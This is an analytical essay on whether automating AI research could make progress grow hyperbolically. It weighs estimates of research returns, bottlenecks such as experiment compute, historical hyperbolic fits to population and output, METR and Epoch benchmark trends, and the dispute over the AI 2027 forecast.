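Ord points out that this equation describes chips running more and more copies of an equally able researcher. He calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably split their effort in the best way.

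That is reasonable, but the bound depends on the assumptions that AI can do all of the research and that λ and β keep their values. The gains may also fail to spread. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research for algorithms to improve faster and faster, so broad capabilities could lag, for instance because good training data for them is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, mostly in tasks such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

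### Estimating λ and β

If research labour and efficiency both grow exponentially, the relative growth rate of A is constant, so the two effects in Jones's equation must cancel. This requires λ times the growth rate of labour to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Dividing one growth rate by the other therefore gives the ratio λ/β, and if this ratio is above 1, full automation makes growth hyperbolic. (Economists often call this ratio r too. It is not the returns exponent, although both pass 1 at the same point.)

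The ratio alone does not determine when the singularity occurs. Both λ = 0.4 with β = 0.32 and λ = 1 with β = 0.8 have a ratio of 1.25, but at the starting rate in the table, the singularity comes after 11.4 years for the first pair and 4.6 years for the second. Erdil and colleagues explain that when labour and efficiency have both grown exponentially, the data contain almost no information about λ and β separately. This is also the situation in which the simple division works.

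They used more elaborate statistics where they could:

| Field | Measure of research input | Estimate of λ/β | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | test games run by its developers | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.4 |
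| Reinforcement learning | authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.9 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above the threshold of 1, and logic solvers are programs that search for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, not systems that learn. For vision and reinforcement learning, the two fields closest to modern AI, the best guess is above 1 but the range extends well below it.

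Each of the last four rows also rests on a single observation, the average doubling time of efficiency over several years or decades, combined with a deliberately vague prior. Erdil and colleagues warn that this is too little data to test whether Jones's equation fits the field at all. Counting authors also leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments. If some of the progress came from bigger experiments, the table overstates the researchers' contribution, and an AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would do worse than these ratios suggest.

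Stockfish is the best-documented case, with 255 observations of its strength and a daily count of tests. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the two gives a ratio of 2.4. The fitted value is 0.83, which is below the threshold of 1 by only a little more than one standard error, so even this series isn't enough to determine the growth type.

*GATE* summarizes all this as a ratio λ/β of about 1.25, with roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in β. With λ at 0.4, the threshold is β = 0.4, which is close to *GATE*'s central value for β of 0.32.

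Davidson's central estimate for Forethought, before he allowed for retraining, was r = 1.2, which is equivalent to λ − β = 0.2. His range for r runs from below 1.1 to 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues also cite his work with Daniel Eth (2025), and work by Erdil and colleagues, as evidence that software progress, excluding feedback from AI labour, does not sustain an acceleration.

### Several loops at once

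A fixed stock of chips is a strict assumption, since AI could also help design better chips, and an economy made richer by AI could buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors, each of which can speed up the others.

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to produce a singularity alone can produce one together. Suppose software quality A improves at a rate of A^0.8 · B^0.3, where B is chip quality, and chip quality improves at a rate of B^0.8 · A^0.3. If either stops improving, the other grows only polynomially. But if both start at the same level, they stay equal, so each grows at a rate of A^1.1, which leads to a singularity. For larger networks of loops, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponents, which plays the role of r for the whole system,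 is above 1.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Their simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, produces a singularity within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This result is much more explosive than the one the *GATE* values give for software alone, but the two calculations differ in more than the extra loops.

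Cunningham and colleagues exclude the larger economic loops from their estimates, partly because those loops are slower. The loops also depend on people's consent. Citing *The Economist*, they report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The case against

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible and that defenders such as Chalmers have not supported them. His reasons include that good ideas get harder to find and that progress runs into bottlenecks.

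Jones's equation already includes the first of these reasons as β, so the disagreement is over whether β is larger than λ. The record of most industries supports Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues summarise it as showing that steady growth in fields from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. The ratio of 0.25 for the US economy is far below the threshold.

Erdil and colleagues reply that this record is weaker than it looks. In the American data, research input and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data are only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. They could not even reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. This undermines the precise figure for the economy, but it does not show that the figure for AI software is above 1, which anyone who expects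 an explosion still has to argue for.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because a ratio from the past may not hold once labour becomes abundant. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that automation could make economic growth explosive, but also that essential tasks that resist automation can hold growth back. Cunningham and colleagues give an example for AI software, in which a system needs two processes that each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by 82%, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises it by 98%, but no improvement to that process alone can quite double it. Growth limited in this way might look hyperbolic for a while and then stop.

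Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks of this kind don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. That is a fair reply, but it replaces one unsupported assumption with another, since nobody has measured how fast AI will take over the hardest research tasks.

Experiments may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Suppose research effort is L^a · E^(1−a), where E is the computing power available for experiments and stays fixed. Then r is 1 + a·λ − β, so with λ/β at 1.25, growth is hyperbolic only if a, the weight of labour, is above 0.8. If labour is useless without more experiments, r falls to 1 − β. More efficient software might let the same chips run more experiments, so that E rises with A, which would remove much of the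 bottleneck. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also help less if training runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining algorithms had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale, so some of the gains appear only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the computing power used for training, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of algorithms, A. If T stays at 1,000, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 1,000, after which further improvements have no effect. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected larger runs every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have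 good reason to look for other kinds.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop from present-day AI. They asked whether the loop could sustain an acceleration, meaning that the relative growth rate rises as A rises, even with a fixed number of people and chips. In terms of the power law, they asked whether r is currently above 1.

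One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. Judging by how scores have risen with computing power, each additional point requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. In recent years, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency has taken about 15% more effort. Automated AI research can therefore sustain an acceleration if each new point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

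For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times faster, which works out to 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would have required a speed-up of almost twelve times.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even the upper figure gives only 4% per point. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code would be a generous measure of research, but using them and spreading the whole rise over the same 16 points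 would give 13% per point.

These comparisons all support the same conclusion, but the 15% figure is uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ widely. The next table varies only the rate of algorithmic improvement and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per index point |
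|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining, small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | pretraining, largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | all algorithms | 13% |
| 10 times | all algorithms | 7% |

If the last row is right and Anthropic's staff judged their speed-up correctly, the loop is already strong enough. If either is wrong, it probably isn't. The comparison of growth rates also uses the same simple division that gave 2.4 instead of 0.83 for Stockfish. An error of that size here would raise the requirement from 15% to about 45%.

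The 9% is also an average, and the gain per point may have changed along the way. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to help more than the last, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the average over those eight would be 17%, above their threshold.

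They also estimate the gain per point from research spending. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the gain should equal the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. With the higher factor, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to get 15% per point. With the lower factor, even the whole budget would fall just short.

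No company publishes that share, though it is clearly rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it was at most 1% before. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending reflects how much OpenAI thinks the help is worth, which is some evidence that it is worth a lot, but it doesn't show how much faster research is progressing.

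There is less evidence on whether AI can do the parts of research that people find hard to delegate. Favaro and Clark compared the decisions of AI systems with those of human researchers at points where a project could go several ways. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On benchmarks, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. One would expect roughly this pattern before a growth spurt that ends at a bottleneck, but it would also fit the early stages of full automation.

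A research note from METR (2026), written by two of the economics paper's nine authors, gives no odds. They call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming. Waiting for the growth curve may not settle the question, because in Burtsev's model AI research can start to amplify its own gains before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without that amplification.

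Anthropic could test this more directly by giving Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, which scores one point lower, to comparable teams and seeing whether the team with Opus 4.8 gets 15% more research done. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper way to test for the bottleneck from experiments, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both.

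## Which growth type the historical and recent data show

Estimates of how AI will affect AI research don't settle which growth type to expect. It can also be hard to identify the type by fitting curves to past data, because curves of different types can stay close together for years. The hyperbola and the exponential below start at the same level, and both initially grow at 10% a year.

| Year | Hyperbola, 1/(1 − t/10) | Exponential, e^(t/10) |
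|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.23 |

A forecaster doesn't know the growth rate beforehand and would pick whichever exponential fits best, so the gap at year 5 is harder to notice than it looks. An exponential that starts at 0.97 and grows at 13.9% a year stays within 3% of the hyperbola for the first five years. By year 8 it is at 2.9, while the hyperbola is at 5.

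### Noise, start dates and formulas

When r = 2, 1/A falls in a straight line, and extending that line to zero gives the date of the singularity. A forecaster might do this for the hyperbola above with only two readings, an exact one at the start and a later one that is 10% too high or too low.

| Year of second reading | Forecast date of the singularity (true date: year 10) |
|---|---|
| 2 | year 7.3 or year 18 |
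| 5 | year 9.2 or year 11.3 |
| 8 | year 9.8 or year 10.3 |

The forecast becomes precise only when most of the wait is over. It also assumes r = 2. If all we know is that A doubled in the first five years, the singularity comes in year 17 with r = 1.5, year 10 with r = 2 and year 6.7 with r = 3. Halfway through those five years, the curves for r = 1.5 and r = 2 differ by only 3%.

The start date of the data matters too, especially if the formula is wrong. Suppose A has in fact grown exponentially at 10% a year, so no singularity is coming, and a forecaster draws a hyperbola with r = 2 through the first and last points. The singularity appears to be 7.7 years away with five years of data, 5.8 with ten, and 1.6 with thirty. The thirty-year hyperbola would noticeably miss the points in between, but the ten-year one would miss them by at most 12%.

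Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the growth formula. A perfect hyperbola can turn into an exponential, as in the example where Solomonoff's AI researchers stop getting faster after ten doublings. An exponential can also turn into a hyperbola. If dA/dt is A up to level 1,000 and A²/1,000 above it, the data look perfectly exponential until A reaches 1,000, and A becomes infinite one unit of time later. Ord would therefore also look at whether returns have been rising or falling, and at how far generation times could shrink.

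### World population

Human population followed a hyperbola for centuries. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the curve N = C/(T − t) to the previous two thousand years of population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The table uses the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner's slightly different constants, C = 200 billion and T = 2025.

| Year | Hyperbola, billions | Actual population, billions |
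|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.9 | about 1 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 40 | 7.9 |

Von Foerster's hyperbolic fit to world population failed after about 1970, and even the number of people added each year has been falling since about 1990. On 13 November 2026, the date for which the fit predicted an infinite population, a little over eight billion people were alive.

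The economist Michael Kremer (1993) offered an explanation for the hyperbola. In his model, more people produce more inventions, and everyone can use them, so the relative growth rate of technology is proportional to population L. People live at subsistence level, so any extra output feeds more people instead of making anyone richer. The relative growth rate of population is then a fixed multiple of technology's, and therefore also proportional to L. With c for the constants, this gives

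dL/dt = c · L²

which is hyperbolic growth with r = 2. Kremer checked the prediction against population estimates covering a million years and found that the growth rate had indeed been roughly proportional to population. Critics object to the idea that a thousand people produce the same number of inventions in any era. S. V. Tsirel, for instance, points out that most inventions came from a few places at special times, such as ancient Greece, Song China and England during the Industrial Revolution.

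The subsistence assumption stopped holding when richer families began to have fewer children. Sandberg reports two attempts to keep the rest of the theory. Sergey Kapitsa kept growth dependent on the square of population but added a limit on how fast people can reproduce, which removes the singularity. Francis Heylighen interpreted the change as a shift towards having fewer children and investing more in each. Heylighen's version seems closer to what happened, because population growth peaked at about 2% a year, well below the biological maximum. Hyperbolic growth can therefore end because people change their behaviour, well before it reaches a physical limit.

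### World output: one hyperbola or three exponentials?

Technology and output could keep accelerating even though population growth no longer is. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The shocks carry forward, so a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy at the start of the next. Modeling shocks this way let Roodman calculate how surprising each observation was, given the earlier ones. In the fitted model, output almost always becomes infinite at a finite date, with a median of 2047.

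Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth should fall in that range if the model has the right amount of randomness. The historical series is smoother than the model predicts, possibly because historians had to fill long gaps with smooth estimates. World output has also grown more slowly in recent decades than the model would have predicted.

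Hanson had earlier proposed a different pattern for the last two million years. In his account, which Sandberg summarises, the economy went through three modes of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry), with doubling times of about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the last, and the economy switched to it in less than one doubling time of the old mode.

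Three successive exponentials, each faster than the last, can look like a hyperbola if the data are sparse. Hanson also tried a hyperbola, and it fitted worse than his three exponentials. That is only moderate evidence for his modes, because a sum of three exponentials has six adjustable constants (three levels and three growth rates), while a hyperbola has at most three. The roughly steady growth of the industrial era is better evidence, since a hyperbola would have kept accelerating.

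A hyperbola gives at least some warning of its singularity because growth keeps speeding up, whereas Hanson's economy grows at a steady exponential rate until a new mode takes over. If the number of doublings per mode stays roughly constant, he expects another transition during the 21st century. If growth again sped up by a factor of 144 to 246, as in the last two transitions, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days, but its growth would still be exponential. Two transitions are very little evidence for the timing or size of a third.

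### Milestones and memory

Kurzweil looked for acceleration in a list of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. In his best-known chart, he plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the first of the two happened, on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a descending straight line.

The physicist Theodore Modis had assembled such a list from several sources, and Kurzweil re-plotted it. Modis concluded from the events that complexity follows an S-shaped curve and that the universe is about halfway up it, while Kurzweil concluded from the same events that the rate of major change doubles every decade. In reply, Modis criticized Kurzweil's method and questioned whether the data were independent. If several lists of milestones draw on the same popular histories, their agreement adds little evidence.

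Memory could produce the pattern without any acceleration. Sandberg notes that we have more information about recent times and that recent events seem more dramatic. He also cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on how easily people cherry-pick milestones to fit their expectations. Suppose someone lists three milestones from the last ten years, three from the rest of the last century, three from the rest of the last millennium, and so on. The gaps between milestones are then roughly proportional to their age, which looks like hyperbolic growth with a singularity at about the date the list was made, whenever that was.

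The results of other milestone studies vary widely. Gerald Hawkins fitted five "mindsteps" with a formula in which each gap is a quarter as long as the last. The formula puts successive steps at 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045, with infinitely many more before 2054. Laurent Nottale and colleagues used economic crises to estimate a singularity at around 2080. D. J. LePoire found that progress in physics followed an S-curve centred on 1925, so its growth had already begun to slow. Because researchers have so much freedom in choosing the events, a good fit to any of these curves is weak evidence of the growth type.

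### METR's doubling times

AI benchmarks avoid the memory problem because evaluators can run old and new models on the same tasks. METR's original study covered models from early 2019 to March 2025 and estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and that an exponential fitted this growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

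The doubling time depends on when the data start. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) published new estimates in January after replacing some tasks and more than doubling the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
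|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't re-run the models from before 2023, so it used their old results in both columns of the first row.)

A quantity that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of about 17. Some of the speed-up in the last two rows comes from the change of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

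In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both reported doubling times of about four months, longer than METR's earlier figure of 89 days. The figures are not strictly comparable, partly because the Institute used the 80% horizon. Still, if the doubling time had kept shrinking, the later figures would probably be shorter.

By then, the best models had reached the limit of what the test could measure. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In January, the set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Any further acceleration that began then would therefore have been harder to detect than earlier acceleration.

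On 20 November 2026, METR published results on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse when the work required judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

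### A single change of slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, suggests that AI progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 works out to about 16 points a year.

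They also agree well with METR's trend. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a rate of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles every four months. The slower rate before April 2024 means it doubled every 7.6 months, close to METR's original figure of seven months.

A single change in the growth rate can look like continuous acceleration. Suppose the horizon doubled every 7.6 months until April 2024 and every four months afterwards, and that models came out evenly from 2019 to the end of 2025. Fits starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 would give doubling times of about 204, 150 and 125 days. The doubling times fall because later windows include less of the slow period, even though growth doesn't accelerate after the break. METR's figures for the 2023 and 2024 fits are lower, at 131 and 89 days, so one break at Epoch's rates explains most of the pattern but not all.

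A plausible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024 and which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do on 43 benchmarks without this written reasoning. Under that condition, the horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019 and is roughly three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5.

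Epoch AI likewise found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found none on a test that gives models no external tools, though that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If the speed-up came from companies expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, it could be temporary, because this training would eventually take up most of the available computing power.

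### How much could be an artefact?

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may raise its difficulty for AI more at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty for AI hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes, so the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

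The best models crossed that easy stretch during the apparent acceleration. In METR's data, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. It then doubled every 113 days, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. This slowdown may be why METR's fit since 2024 gave a shorter doubling time than later readings. But the easy stretch can't explain the whole speed-up, because growth beyond it was almost twice as fast as before 2024. The comparison is also rough, because Opus 4.5's horizon could be anything from under three hours to over twelve, and GPT-4o had barely improved on GPT-4 within the same easy stretch.

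Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect each model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these times. A systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

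Other work may also follow a different trend from METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. A constant gap would not change the growth type, but Naam also finds that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. This is a good reason to doubt that the benchmark's doubling time applies to research. However, the evidence covers only a few months at one company, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as models improve.

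### A second acceleration?

The strongest evidence for continued acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, including scores for unreleased models. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

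The result depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. But when METR included all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders.

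Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats, including that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even if the new rate is right, the growth type remains unclear. The pace of progress would have roughly doubled in April 2024 and again in October 2025. If the pace kept doubling every eighteen months, the index would grow exponentially. Since the index behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, the horizon would grow double-exponentially, without a singularity. The two jumps could also come from two separate inventions, with no further acceleration. The public record to September 2026 best fits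 one change of slope, and the Anthropic data make a second one fairly likely at that company.

### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, popularized the idea of super-exponential growth in the time horizon. In the forecast behind it, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Such a curve becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. In the power law, it is a hyperbola with r of about 1.15.

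If the first doubling takes four months, the curve compares with an ordinary exponential as follows.

| Months | Exponential growth | Doublings that shorten by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 415 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 40 | 1,024 times | no finite value |

After a year, the difference is much smaller than METR's uncertainty about a single model, so even accurate data from the first year would hardly help to choose between them.

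A physicist writing as titotal published the best-known criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, in June 2025. He argued that AI 2027 had not justified its super-exponential curve, and that the curve largely determined the forecast, which barely depended on how capable AI already was. With the numbers in the table, a horizon of one hour grows to a working month of 167 hours in 22 months on the super-exponential curve. Starting from one second instead would add only 13 months, compared with four years on the exponential curve.

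Lifland agreed that the critique had found real errors, and he corrected some, but he defended the curve. His main reason was that each doubling in task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Going from a one-day project to a two-day one may require learning to plan, but someone who can carry out a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. He also relied on the disputed argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon.

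The argument about skills is plausible, but it doesn't imply that each doubling is 10% shorter or that the shortening has already begun. Titotal's objection therefore still applies to the dates, even if Lifland is right about the eventual shape of the curve. The group's later AI Futures Model separates two causes of acceleration. Later doublings of the horizon need less effective compute, and AI's contribution to research makes effective compute grow faster. The first cause alone can make the horizon infinite at a finite level of effective compute, and automation only brings forward the date when that level is reached.

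By late 2026, people could cite the scenario as either too fast or too slow. Naam points out that the original curve had AI completing tasks that take people months by then, while the extrapolation from METR's trend implies only about nine hours at 80% success. Mowshowitz considers a doubling in the pace of AI research to be several months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right, because Naam compares task lengths and Mowshowitz compares the pace of research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying in reaction to the recent evidence that the explosion seems set for "2027 after all". In the same article, a sceptic says METR's report on Anthropic "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

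Mowshowitz himself, writing as thezvi, warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can greatly shift the dates. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, after 80 months if it takes 5% less, and after 33 years if it takes 1% less. ErnestScribbler's alternative analyses changed the estimated doubling time by up to 10%, which is as much as the *AI 2027* curve shortens it from one doubling to the next.
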